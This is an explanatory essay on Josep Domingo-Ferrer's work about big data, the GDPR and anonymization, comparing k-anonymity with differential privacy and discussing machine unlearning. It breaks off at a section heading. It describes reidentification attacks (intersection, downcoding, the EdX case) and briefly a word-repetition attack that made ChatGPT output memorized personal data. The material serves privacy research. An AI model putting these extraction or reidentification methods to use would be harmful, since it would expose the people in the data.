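# Josep Domingo-Ferrer on big data, the GDPR and anonymization

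## How big data conflict with the principles of data protection

Josep Domingo-Ferrer is a computer scientist at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Catalonia, where he has directed the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy. He works on statistical disclosure control, which alters data about people so that analysts can study groups without learning about individuals. In 2015 he and his colleague Jordi Soria-Comas examined how this work and the law around it would cope with big data, the large, varied and fast-growing collections that companies and public bodies assemble from many sources. They concluded that big data conflict with most accepted principles of data protection, and that anonymization is the best tool for reducing the conflict.

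*Personal data* are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the *data subject*. The *controller* is the organization that decides why and how to process them. *Secondary use* is use for a purpose other than the one the controller collected the data for. The main EU data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018.

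*Pseudonymization* replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes, and the data stay personal for anyone able to reverse it. *Anonymization* changes the data so that nobody can identify the people in them, which takes the data outside the GDPR. Deleting names is rarely enough, because of *quasi-identifiers*, sets of attributes that are harmless singly but may together point to one person. In the 2018 conference paper *Big Data Anonymization Requirements vs Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of age, gender, postcode and education. A postcode may contain only one woman over 70 with a doctorate. Anyone who has a list of names with the same attributes can match her to her record, which is called *reidentification*. *Attribute disclosure* can happen without reidentification. If five records fit her description and all five show the same diagnosis, an attacker learns her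 diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

### Nine principles and six conflicts

Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *Big Data Privacy*, start from nine principles that data protection laws shared before big data. Processing must be lawful. If the controller relies on consent, that consent must be simple, specific, informed and explicit. The controller must fix a legitimate purpose before collecting any data (purpose limitation), then collect only the data necessary for that purpose and keep it no longer than necessary (data minimization). The controller must also explain the processing in terms people can understand. Data subjects may see, correct and erase their data. Finally, controllers must keep the data secure, be able to demonstrate compliance (accountability) and build in privacy from the start.

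The list comes from a report that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote for ENISA, the EU's network and information security agency. The agency published it on 12 January 2015, according to ENISA's *Deciphering the landscape for Privacy by Design* (2015). The GDPR was then only a draft. That December, D'Acquisto, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2015) wrote in a second ENISA report, *Privacy by design in big data*, that the negotiations were in their final stage and that a 1995 directive was still the law in force. They expected the new regulation to keep the core principles, and it did.

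Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer illustrate the danger with Target, an American retailer, using a story that the journalist Charles Duhigg told in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012. Target built a model to predict which customers were pregnant, so as to send them coupons for baby products early and shape their buying habits. A father complained that his daughter, still at high school, had received coupons for baby clothes. She turned out to be pregnant, and he had not known. (D'Acquisto and colleagues attribute the prediction to her web searches, whereas Duhigg described a model built on purchases.)

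A European shop that did the same would run into all six conflicts that the two authors list. Customers provide purchase data in order to buy things, and the shop violates purpose limitation by later using the data to guess at pregnancies. Customers cannot consent to this use because nobody has told them about it. Without a purpose or consent, lawfulness is doubtful. The shop also violates data minimization by keeping every purchase on file in case it one day proves informative. The daughter cannot exercise her individual rights to see or delete her pregnancy score because she does not know it exists. A controller that breaks the other rules also fails on accountability, since it cannot demonstrate that it keeps them. This last conflict is hardly a separate one, because it would vanish if the others did.

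Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Controllers often use big data for purposes unknown at the time of collection.
2. Valid consent has to refer to a stated purpose.
3. So data subjects have not validly consented to those uses.
4. Without consent and a fixed purpose, the processing is of doubtful lawfulness.
5. The principles cover only data about identifiable people.
6. So controllers should anonymize the data, after which the principles no longer stand in the way.

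The authors say only that anonymized data "may be viewed" as no longer personal, and they see problems with both weak and strong anonymization. Weak anonymization leaves people open to reidentification as data about them accumulate, while strong anonymization may stop analysts from linking records across sources. They find that neither of the two main mathematical standards for anonymized data fits big data without difficulty. They also concede that anonymization hampers uses aimed at a specific individual, as in their own example of Target. The company could have studied anonymized purchases to learn what expectant mothers buy, but it could not have mailed a coupon to an anonymous customer.

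### Whether missing consent makes the processing unlawful

Missing consent is a weak reason to doubt that processing is lawful. Domingo-Ferrer and his co-authors themselves list other grounds. Processing can also be lawful because a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests or a public interest requires it, or because the processor has legitimate interests compatible with the subject's rights. D'Acquisto and colleagues name consent, contract and legitimate interest as the grounds most likely to matter for big data under the 1995 directive. So a shop does not break the law merely by analysing its sales records without asking anyone.

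The argument can be repaired. Every ground other than consent requires the processing to be necessary for some purpose, and a controller that cannot state the purpose cannot show necessity. The argument then depends on purpose limitation, which is looser in the GDPR than the six steps suggest. Article 5(1)(b) forbids only further processing that is incompatible with the original purpose, and it treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the controller applies the safeguards of Article 89. For other new uses, Article 6(4) lists factors for the controller to weigh, including the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as pseudonymization. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing for legitimate interests unless the data subject's interests or rights override them.

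If the imaginary European shop worked out which purchases tend to precede a birth across all its customers, that would look like statistics. Sending coupons to one teenager would not, because under Recital 162 nobody may use statistical results to support decisions about a particular person. Pregnancy is also health data, which Article 9 allows the shop to process only with explicit consent or under one of a short list of exceptions, and a retailer's legitimate interest is not among them. The paper's conclusion is therefore right for Target-style marketing, though for a narrower reason than the one it gives, but its inference fails for much aggregate analysis.

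Anonymization works best for studies of whole populations, where the law is already fairly permissive, and it rules out personal targeting, the use whose lawfulness is most in doubt. It is still quite useful to controllers that want to keep data indefinitely or share them widely. Article 89 requires researchers and statisticians to use data that do not identify anyone whenever their purpose allows it. But anonymization does not restore data subjects' rights of access and erasure, because those rights no longer apply once the data are anonymous.

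### Erasure from a trained model

Machine learning raises the same conflicts. Developers of large language models train them on more text than anyone could read, which people put on the web for other reasons, and most of those people cannot know whether their words were included. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can be a lawful ground for developing and deploying AI models, subject to a case-by-case test. It refused to presume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a model is not anonymous, Article 17 of the GDPR, which entitles people to have their data erased "without undue delay", may apply to it.

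Erasure is especially hard to carry out in a trained model. A controller can delete a row from a database, but training spreads the influence of each record over a very large number of parameters, and models memorize some of their training data. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote, describes an attack in which researchers made ChatGPT repeat the word "poem" until it began to output memorized training text, including personal data. The survey defines forgetting as *exact* if a method produces models with the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch without the records in question, and as *approximate* if the distance between the two distributions stays below an agreed threshold. Retraining from scratch meets the exact standard by definition but takes far too much computation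 to repeat for every request. Most of the less demanding methods, known as *machine unlearning*, come without proof that they meet either standard.

By 2026, doubts about unlearning had sharpened. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that much of what researchers call unlearning only trains a model to refuse or to give a different answer. They would reserve the word for methods judged against a retrained model. They note that supposedly forgotten material comes back when someone paraphrases the question, asks in another language, fine-tunes the model briefly on more data or stores its parameters at lower precision. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), who review research up to August 2026 in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, agree that such recovery tests can show that apparently successful unlearning has failed, but warn that some tests raise false alarms. They also point out,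 as the earlier survey hardly did, that an AI assistant may hold the data in search indexes, caches and long-term memory, which cleaning the model does not affect. They found no demonstration that data can be removed from a whole system and stay removed through later updates. Enforcement is also unsettled. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but OpenAI later had the decision set aside in court.

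Domingo-Ferrer's own proposal extends the last two steps of the 2015 argument to models. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2025) maintain that anonymizing a person's data satisfies the right to be forgotten without removing them, because anonymized data are no longer personal. A developer following their method first anonymizes the training data under a formal guarantee and trains a base model on the result. The developer then fine-tunes a copy on the original data to recover accuracy, and deploys that copy. When someone requests erasure, the developer fine-tunes the base model again on everyone else's original data, so the requester's record can influence the new model only through its anonymized version. Domingo-Ferrer and his colleagues report that, in tests on four data sets of tables and images, their method balanced accuracy, computation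 and forgetting better than other methods with guarantees.

Whether this counts as erasure depends on what one thinks the right protects. In one variant, the developer shuffles quasi-identifiers among groups of at least *k* similar records and leaves the confidential values unchanged, so an attacker has at most a 1/*k* chance of linking a record to its owner. The model has still learned from the requester's confidential values, which is not unlearning by the standard of Yoon and colleagues. The other variant uses differential privacy, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, limits the influence of training records but does not carry out a later request to remove one. If the right protects people only against being identifiable, the method may be enough, provided the protected data are legally anonymous. Either way, it addresses only erasure. Until a request arrives, the model in use is trained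 on the raw data, and the authors themselves call it unprotected, so the questions of purpose and consent remain unresolved.

### Regulating collection or regulating use

If big data and the principles conflict, one could also change the principles. Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer report a view that, to avoid hampering technology, the law should leave collection alone and restrict only harmful uses, or even trust companies to regulate themselves. The opposing view is that the harm begins with collection. For this side they cite five dangers from a 2013 paper by Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans:

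- Attackers may steal the data, and a bigger store is a more attractive target.
- Employees may misuse them.
- The controller may put them to secondary uses that the subject does not want.
- The company may change its policies.
- Governments may obtain access without due legal guarantees.

In *Privadesa en temps de megadades* ("Privacy in the age of big data"), his inaugural speech to the Catalan academy, the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, Domingo-Ferrer (2016) calls the two camps minimalist and maximalist and says the large internet companies contribute most to the minimalist camp. He cites WhatsApp's then-recent unilateral decision to share users' phone numbers with Facebook, its owner, and Edward Snowden's revelations about how the US National Security Agency accessed the data of internet companies' users. As an example of unwanted secondary use, he imagines a patient who opposes contraception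 and whose health records are used in research on new contraceptives.

The minimalists do have a case. People cannot judge in advance what a data set will be good for, and D'Acquisto and colleagues, who do not support unlimited collection, concede that notice and consent fail to give proper transparency with big data. A law about use could also forbid two of the five dangers, employee misuse and unwanted secondary use. But such a law binds the controller and does not stop a thief, and it gives little protection against a government that can rewrite it. It is also hard to enforce, because people rarely complain about uses they never hear of. On balance the maximalists have the stronger case, and EU law supports them, since the GDPR counts collection itself as processing.

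That result poses a problem for the 2015 remedy. In standard disclosure control, the controller keeps the original data secret and releases an altered version. Even if the release is safe, the original can still be stolen, misused or handed over, and all five dangers apply to it. Anonymization meets the maximalists' objection only if it happens before the controller gets the data or if the controller then destroys the original. This condition matters more the less one trusts controllers.

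### "Nihilists" and "fundamentalists"

In both the speech and the 2018 paper, Domingo-Ferrer places himself between two extremes: *nihilists*, who hold that privacy is impossible with big data, and *fundamentalists*, who protect privacy however much this reduces the usefulness of the data. He calls nihilism ethically undesirable and fundamentalism unworkable in practice. He proposes a middle way, in which released data should give nearly the same statistics as the original data without letting anyone reconstruct a particular person's profile with certainty.

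He counts as nihilists governments that put security first, companies and some researchers who find privacy a hindrance, internet firms that trade free services for data, and data brokers, who compile and sell personal files. According to his speech, one broker, Acxiom, held data on more than 700 million people. The label suits few of them. Stephen Brobst, then chief technology officer of the analytics company Teradata, comes closest, since by Domingo-Ferrer's account he called it delusional to hope for any privacy at all. But by the same account, Brobst also said that people can at most expect collectors not to misuse their data, which is close to the minimalist position on use. Domingo-Ferrer includes David Omand, a former British security coordinator, for warning that citizens would have to sacrifice privacy to fight terrorism, but that warning assumes they still have some privacy to give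 up. The brokers, as Domingo-Ferrer himself puts it, "claim nothing", and their business doesn't depend on the view that privacy is dead.

"Fundamentalist" is the less fair of the two names. Domingo-Ferrer uses it in the speech for the cryptographers who introduced differential privacy in 2006, a method that adds enough random noise to results to hide whether any one person is in the data. He says that for a cryptographer, privacy has absolute priority and usefulness comes second, if it counts at all. But the method has an adjustable parameter for trading protection against accuracy, which suggests that its inventors did care about usefulness. He also mocks researchers in the field for trying to loosen the definition to make the data more useful, yet he cites his own group's work toward the same end. His underlying technical complaint is that data protected this way are too noisy for open-ended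 exploration.

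## Whether k-anonymity and differential privacy can protect big data

The two main *privacy models* are *k-anonymity*, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998, and differential privacy, whose noise Domingo-Ferrer complains about. A privacy model is a mathematical condition on the released data, or on the method that produces them, which the data protector sets in advance to limit disclosure. Statistical offices traditionally worked by trial and error. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) describes how an office masks the data, measures how useful they still are and how much risk remains, and adjusts the settings until both are acceptable. This gives assurance only against the attacks the office thought to test. With a privacy model, the limit on risk should follow from the condition itself, without any need to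 test the output.

Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer pointed out in 2015 that most privacy models were designs for a single data set that never changes. For big data they set three requirements:

- *Composability.* The guarantee should survive, perhaps in weakened form, when someone combines several releases that each satisfy the model. Many sources publish big data independently, and none of them controls what the others release.
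- *Low computational cost.* The work should grow roughly in line with the number of records, *n*. For a million records, a cost of *n* ln *n* means about 14 million steps and a cost of *n*² means a trillion.
- *Linkability.* Analysts should be able to join records of the same person from separately anonymized data sets, since this is how big data come about. The links should be less accurate than in the original data, because each one also tells an attacker more about the person.

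In 2018 Domingo-Ferrer added the two aims of his middle way, which matter for small data too but are harder to meet with big data:

- *Protection.* The more sources cover the same people, the more attributes an attacker has for matching.
- *Utility for exploratory analysis.* The results should hold up in a broad range of analyses, because the protector cannot foresee what analysts will look for.

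Linkability is in tension with privacy requirements, because anything that helps an analyst link two records of the same patient also helps an attacker do the same.

### k-anonymity

A data set is *k*-anonymous with respect to a quasi-identifier if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* records. The records that share a combination form a class. An attacker who knows a woman's age, gender and postcode can find her class but not her record, so has at most a 1/*k* chance of picking the right one. Protectors usually form the classes by generalizing values (an age of 34 becomes 30–39), by suppressing them, or by *microaggregation*, which groups similar records and replaces their quasi-identifier values with the group's average.

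The bound applies to one release at a time. Suppose a patient has attended two hospitals for the same illness, and each hospital publishes a 3-anonymous data set. An attacker who knows the patient's age and postcode finds the patient's class in both. The diagnoses in one class are flu, diabetes and HIV, and those in the other are asthma, fracture and HIV. Only HIV is in both, so the attacker learns the patient's diagnosis even though each data set is 3-anonymous.

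This *intersection attack* works when the releases have people in common and contain the same confidential attribute. Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer thought it was hard to rule out with big data. In 2018 Domingo-Ferrer was more hopeful, and suggested that protectors could coordinate so that a person who appears in two data sets is in a class with the same *k* people in both. That may work for two hospitals in one health service. Unrelated companies would first have to find out which customers they share, and doing so is itself a privacy problem.

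*k*-anonymity also does not rule out attribute disclosure within a single release. Two extensions address this problem. *l-diversity* requires at least *l* "well-represented" confidential values in each class, but it can increase disclosure when a condition is rare. If 1% of the people in a data set have a disease, a class in which half the members have it is as diverse as possible, yet it raises an attacker's estimate of the chance that each member has the disease from 1% to 50%. *t-closeness* requires the distribution of confidential values in each class to stay within a distance *t* of the distribution in the whole data set.

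Finding the *k*-anonymous version that loses the least information is NP-hard, so practical algorithms approximate it. Incognito takes time proportional to the number of records, *n*, but exponential in the number of quasi-identifier attributes, so it suits long tables with few such attributes. Mondrian, which generalizes several attributes together, takes time proportional to about *n* ln *n*. MDAV, a microaggregation algorithm that Domingo-Ferrer co-developed, takes time proportional to *n*² and needs the data split into blocks first. Analysts can link two *k*-anonymous data sets at least by matching a person's classes, and sometimes by matching the exact records if the data sets share a confidential attribute.

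### Differential privacy

Let D₁ and D₂ be any two data sets that differ in one person's record, M a randomized procedure, and S any set of possible outputs. M gives ε-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a certain man is in a clinic's database, seeing the output can raise that to at most about 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5.

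The usual way to satisfy the inequality is to add random noise. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, set the scale of the noise to the query's *sensitivity* divided by ε, which is the standard recipe. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the true answer. One patient changes a count by 1, so at ε = 1 the noise is typically about 1, which hardly matters in a count of thousands. Releasing individual records needs far more noise, because each value depends entirely on one person. If incomes range up to a million euros, the noise on each income is typically about a million euros too, which is why Domingo-Ferrer complains about noise.

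Under differential privacy, the ε values of several releases about the same people add up. Five releases at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 5, which raises the permitted factor from 2.7 to 148. To keep the total at 1, the protector would have to make each release at ε = 0.2, with five times the noise. If five releases at ε = 1 cover entirely different people, the total stays at 1.

Adding noise takes little computation, which grows in proportion to *n*. But if the protector adds noise to every attribute, analysts generally cannot link records across data sets. They can if some attributes stay unchanged, but then the data set as a whole is no longer differentially private. Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer acknowledge this for data sets in which only some values are synthetic.

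### The verdicts of 2015 and 2018

In 2015 Domingo-Ferrer and his co-author favored neither *k*-anonymity nor differential privacy. They saw workable ways to limit computation and provide linkability under both. Composability was the main weakness of *k*-anonymity and a strength of differential privacy. In 2018 Domingo-Ferrer still found neither model entirely satisfactory, but wrote that *k*-anonymity "seems more amenable" to anonymizing big data.

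The definitions of *k*-anonymity and differential privacy had not changed in those three years, but he had added utility to his criteria, and he calls the lack of it the "killing problem" of differential privacy. He had also come to think that coordination could make *k*-anonymity composable. Adding utility is sound if the aim is to publish individual records for open-ended analysis. The point about coordination is doubtful, because he had argued for requiring composability on the grounds that the sources of big data act independently.

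### Attacks on k-anonymity

Anyone applying *k*-anonymity has to decide which attributes attackers might know. The computer scientist Damien Desfontaines, in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, objects that all guarantees are lost if this guess is wrong. An attacker might also tamper with the data, for example by opening fake accounts with an online service until a class reaches size *k* with only one real person in it.

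*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) describes a real release in which experts wrongly guessed which attributes could identify people. Harvard and MIT had published data on 476,532 students of their online platform EdX after experts made the data 5-anonymous to comply with US education privacy law. The experts had not treated course certificates as part of a quasi-identifier, although students display them on LinkedIn. Cohen searched LinkedIn for 135 students with unusual sets of certificates and reidentified three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. The data showed that each of the three had failed to complete a course. The experts had also protected 17 sets of attributes separately but not in combination, and 33,925 students were unique when all the sets were combined. Harvard and MIT replaced the data set with a heavily redacted one after Cohen told them.

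Cohen's *downcoding* attack can work even if every attribute is treated, as a precaution, as part of the quasi-identifier. It requires that the software generalize along a fixed hierarchy and no more than it has to. Suppose a data set records whether each of four people is old and whether each is rich, and *k* is 2. Two people are neither old nor rich, and the other two are old, but only one of them is rich. The software publishes two records as "not old, not rich" and two as "old, wealth withheld". If the two old people had been alike in wealth, the software would not have withheld it. So the attacker infers that exactly one of them is rich and can replace the two identical records with two different ones, which breaks 2-anonymity. Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, including a fairly natural clustered kind, an attacker can undo much of the generalization in a constant fraction of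 the records with near certainty.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that protectors very rarely use minimum generalization, because it is hard to compute. The usual shortcuts generalize more than necessary, and nobody can reverse suppression or averaging. They seem to be right about current practice, since Cohen knew of no free software that guarantees minimality. Their point about computation is weaker. Finding the best generalization overall is hard, but downcoding needs only an output that would break *k*-anonymity if it were any more specific, and Cohen notes that finding one is tractable. Their reply also does not address the EdX reidentifications, which did not depend on minimality.

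They too recommend handling the guessing problem by treating every attribute as a quasi-identifier when in doubt. This makes the data less useful, but they point out that a differentially private data set has noise on every attribute anyway, while *k*-anonymity requires changing only the records whose combination of values is too rare.

They do accept that basing a definition on the form of the output is a flaw. Their remedy is *probabilistic k-anonymity*, which Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer introduced in 2012. Under this definition, an attacker may know the released data, the method that produced them and any external data set with names, but must have at most a 1/*k* chance of correctly linking any named record to its counterpart in the release. Shuffling quasi-identifiers within groups of similar records, as in Domingo-Ferrer's unlearning method, can meet this condition and keeps the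 overall distribution of every attribute intact. A method that attackers can reverse, such as the one Cohen attacked, does not meet it.

This is a better definition, but the protector still has to show that a method meets it. Shuffling keeps the risk to 1/*k* only if attackers do not know the values that stay in place. Someone who knows a neighbour's exact salary could use it to find the record and read the diagnosis next to it. So the protector must still guess what attackers know, or shuffle everything and lose many of the relationships analysts want to study.

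Desfontaines raises another objection, which probabilistic *k*-anonymity only partly answers. An algorithm could publish one data set if a person named Camille has HIV and a different one otherwise. Both data sets can be *k*-anonymous, yet anyone who knows the algorithm learns Camille's status. Desfontaines says nobody would use such an algorithm, but it shows that anonymity has to be a property of the process and not only of its output. Probabilistic *k*-anonymity takes the process into account, but it limits only the linking of records, and the attacker here doesn't need to link any.

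### How much protection a large ε gives

Differential privacy does not require guessing what attackers know, so its guarantee holds even against one who knows every other record. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) lists among the merits of differential privacy that it can account for future attacks as well as current ones and can measure the loss of privacy over several releases. In the viewpoint *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020), Domingo-Ferrer and his co-authors agree that it needs no assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, but add that it does assume independent records.

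They object to the values of ε that organizations choose. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, regards values up to about 1 as safe. According to the viewpoint, Apple used 6 in its desktop system and 14 in iOS 10, with 43 in some test versions, and Google used up to 9 in RAPPOR, a system for collecting data from users. At ε = 14 the permitted factor is about 1.2 million, and Frank McSherry, another of the inventors, called such a value pointless. Apple also added up ε only within a single day, which treats the same person's data from different days as unrelated. In their 2025 paper, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite a US Census Bureau budget of more than 50.

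These are extreme cases. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, surveyed 140 deployments and found a median ε of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic research. But they converted ε to a daily figure for organizations that collect data continually, so the medians do not show how privacy loss accumulates over months.

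Domingo-Ferrer argued in 2018 that even ε = 2 is too weak, using a mathematical link between differential privacy and *t*-closeness. If a confidential attribute has five equally common values, a level of *t*-closeness that corresponds to ε = 2 would let one value make up 54% of a class instead of 20%. An attacker who finds someone's class could then make a much better guess at that person's value.

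He and Sánchez conclude that with a large ε, whoever protects the data must still test the output for leaks, which removes the main reason for using a privacy model. They think differential privacy works best for its original purpose, answering interactive queries from analysts, who ask for counts or averages and never see the records. After analyzing ten years of deployments, Del Vasto Terrientes and Sánchez (2025) reach the same view in *Critical analysis of real-world Differential Privacy applications from the last decade*, a talk that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote.

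The argument about testing is good, as long as one remembers that e^ε is an upper bound. With a large ε, the theorem no longer rules out a leak, but the data may still not leak. Amin (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, calls differential privacy the gold standard for releasing statistics, but says that its core promise, to make confidential data widely available for accurate analysis, remains unfulfilled.

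Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that neither family of models does well when data about the same people are released repeatedly. Two overlapping *k*-anonymous data sets can reduce a person's class from *k* people to one in a single step. Under differential privacy, the ε values add up, so the protector at least knows the total. They object that the protection weakens exponentially as ε grows, but admit that no other model performs better here. The concession is serious because shops, phones and search engines collect data about the same people every day.

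### Accuracy in machine learning

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, so that the finished model reveals little about any one training example. The usual method is DP-SGD, which Google and Meta have used and which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) still describes as the state of the art. At each training step, the developer caps the influence of every example and adds noise before updating the model. The steps reuse the same data, so the privacy loss accumulates over thousands of them.

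Domingo-Ferrer's group has long argued that training models with differential privacy reduces their accuracy too much. The group's 2020 viewpoint cites a 2016 experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell from 86% without differential privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. The group's longer 2023 review, *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, argues that developers keep their models accurate by setting the parameters so loosely that they lose the formal privacy guarantee.

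Newer results support the complaint about accuracy, at least for image models trained from scratch with a small ε. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) gives 56.4% as the best DP-SGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, while the same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. The paper's own method reaches 82.96% at the same ε, but it protects only the images, not their labels, so it would be of little use for medical scans, where the label may be the diagnosis.

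The results are somewhat better for language models. In 2025 Google released *VaultGemma*, which has a billion parameters and was then the largest open-weight language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Google reported an ε of at most 2 and performance at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. So private training at a moderate ε is feasible, but it makes the model considerably less capable.

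However, the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not a person. If someone's writing fills five sequences, the bound for that person is closer to ε = 10. The 2020 viewpoint raised the same problem about models trained on people's own devices. If every record on a phone concerns its owner, hiding any single record does not hide the owner.

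## Who should anonymize the data: the 2019 talk on the GDPR

Under standard disclosure control, the controller keeps the original data, so all the dangers of collecting it remain. In *Personal Big Data, GDPR and Anonymization*, a keynote at the Flexible Query Answering Systems conference, Domingo-Ferrer (2019) looked for ways to avoid this. He argued that the GDPR's duties are very difficult to meet when many controllers exchange and merge personal data for secondary use, and he did not expect companies or even governments to give up such use. He proposed anonymization, which he described as "legitimately circumventing the legal restrictions" on personal data.

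However, anonymizing personal data is itself processing, since Article 4(2) counts alteration as processing, so the controller needs a lawful ground for it as well as for the original collection. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) warn in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, a report for the UK's official statisticians, that limiting disclosure does not by itself protect privacy, which also calls for a much deeper ethical audit of the processing.

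In the keynote, Domingo-Ferrer complains that people currently have to trust too many controllers, that each privacy model has its own ad hoc method, and that anonymized data are hard to merge and explore.

### Distrust of controllers

Twenty years earlier, Domingo-Ferrer said, national statistical offices and a few others were the only organizations that explicitly gathered data on citizens, and people often trusted them because of their legal status. Nobody can assume that people trust every app, shop and data broker as much. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar (2015), in *New Directions in Anonymization*, had already observed that the party releasing the data usually bears the legal responsibility and so prefers methods that let it make all the choices, which the people in the data then have to trust.

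One answer is *local anonymization*, in which people anonymize their own data before any controller receives it. In *Directions in Big Data Anonymisation*, a talk in Cambridge, Domingo-Ferrer (2016) presented it as a way to reduce the controller's power over individuals. The drawback, as D'Acquisto and colleagues explain, is that people tend to mask their data too much because, unlike a controller with the whole data set, they cannot see which records are unusual and need the most protection.

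### Randomized response

The oldest local method is *randomized response*, which survey researchers devised in the 1960s for questions such as "Did you take drugs last month?" Suppose everyone answers truthfully with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. If 30% have taken drugs, the share who report "yes" is

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40.

The collector knows the probabilities and can calculate the true rate as (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30. But of the 40% who report "yes", only 22.5 percentage points are true cases, so a "yes" is true only 56% of the time, and anyone who gave that answer can plausibly deny that it was true.

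Randomized response also satisfies differential privacy. In the drug survey, ε is the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or about 1.1. In his 2018 paper, Domingo-Ferrer uses this connection as a second argument that ε = 2 protects privacy too weakly. At that level, people whose true value is 1 might give a certain answer with probability 0.7389, and people whose true value is 2 might give it with probability 0.1. If both values were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees that answer can be 88% sure that the true value is 1. Under the same assumption, the figure for the drug survey is 75%.

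The observer's certainty depends on how common the value is. If only 1% of people have value 1, someone who gives the same answer is only 7% likely to have it. His general measure of deniability is also questionable. It is the entropy of the true answer given the reported one, which for a yes/no question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (even odds). In the drug survey, a reported "yes" nearly doubles the probability that the person's true answer is "yes", from 30% to 56%, yet it also raises the entropy from 0.88 to 0.99 bits, which by this measure means more deniability.

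### Many attributes at once

Big data analysts want whole records because they look for relationships between attributes. Ten attributes with five possible values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If people randomize the whole record as a single answer, the collector has to estimate the frequency of every combination, and even with a million participants most combinations would be empty. If people randomize each attribute separately, the collector can estimate how many smoke and how many have lung disease, but can't estimate well whether they are the same people. Privacy also weakens, because the ε values add up. Ten yes/no answers at ε = 1.1 each add up to 11. To keep the total at 1.1, people would have to answer each question truthfully only 53% of the time, close to the 50% at which answers carry no information.

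In *Multi-Dimensional Randomized Response*, Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2020) tried a compromise in which people randomize strongly related attributes together and the rest separately. To find out which attributes are related without seeing the true records, the collector first asks people for records with every attribute randomized separately. The authors prove that this shrinks all the covariances (measures of how two attributes vary together) by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Finally, the collector reweights the randomized records until the totals for each attribute match the estimated true totals.

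They tested this on Adult, a standard data set of more than 32,500 records. The eight attributes they used have 1,814,400 possible combinations, about 56 for every record. When people kept their true values with probability 0.5 or 0.7, grouping and reweighting made narrow queries much more accurate. At 0.1 or 0.3, both steps were counterproductive because the randomization had destroyed most of the relationships the steps were meant to use.

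The refinements by Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas helped only at settings where the formal privacy guarantee was far too weak by Domingo-Ferrer's own standard. By the paper's formula, a probability of 0.5 gives each person's eight answers a total ε of about 14, the same value that he and his co-authors criticized in Apple's iOS 10 that year. The two researchers say that they were not aiming for a given level of differential privacy, and each single answer remains uncertain.

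Later work has not settled the question. In *Castell*, Kikuchi, Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2022) proposed another scheme because the growth in combinations still increased computation and reduced accuracy. In *λ-randomization*, Ruiz (2026), from the same university as Domingo-Ferrer, again names this growth as a main pitfall and offers a protocol with one parameter per attribute, which needs little computation but does not put more people into each combination. The hardest case, which the 2020 paper left open, is one in which all the attributes are so closely related that treating any of them as independent ruins the estimates. Location and purchase histories are probably close to this case.

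### Collaborative anonymization

Local anonymization does not suit *k*-anonymity, because nobody can form a group of *k* people alone. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe a protocol in which people do it together:

1. Participants share their quasi-identifiers, such as age and postcode, so that any of them can work out and publish groups of *k* similar people.
2. Each participant sends the confidential value, such as a diagnosis, through an anonymous channel, labelled only with the group's number.

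The protocol produces a *k*-anonymous data set without a trusted controller, and nobody has to mask their data more than *k*-anonymity requires. Domingo-Ferrer thinks people would follow it out of self-interest, a property he calls *co-utility*. If one member of a group of five becomes identifiable, the others are each hidden among only four people, so every member gains by protecting the rest.

That reasoning fails if some participants are not real. An attacker could invent four people with the target's age and postcode, recognize their made-up diagnoses in the group of five, and infer that the fifth diagnosis is the target's. The two authors leave this problem to further research. The first step also shows the other participants roughly who is taking part, which is itself a disclosure in a survey of HIV patients. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Busa-Fekete and colleagues pursue the same aim in *Statistical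 anonymity* (2022). They study protocols that give the central curator less information while keeping a statistical form of *k*-anonymity, and discuss an extension with no curator.

### The permutation paradigm

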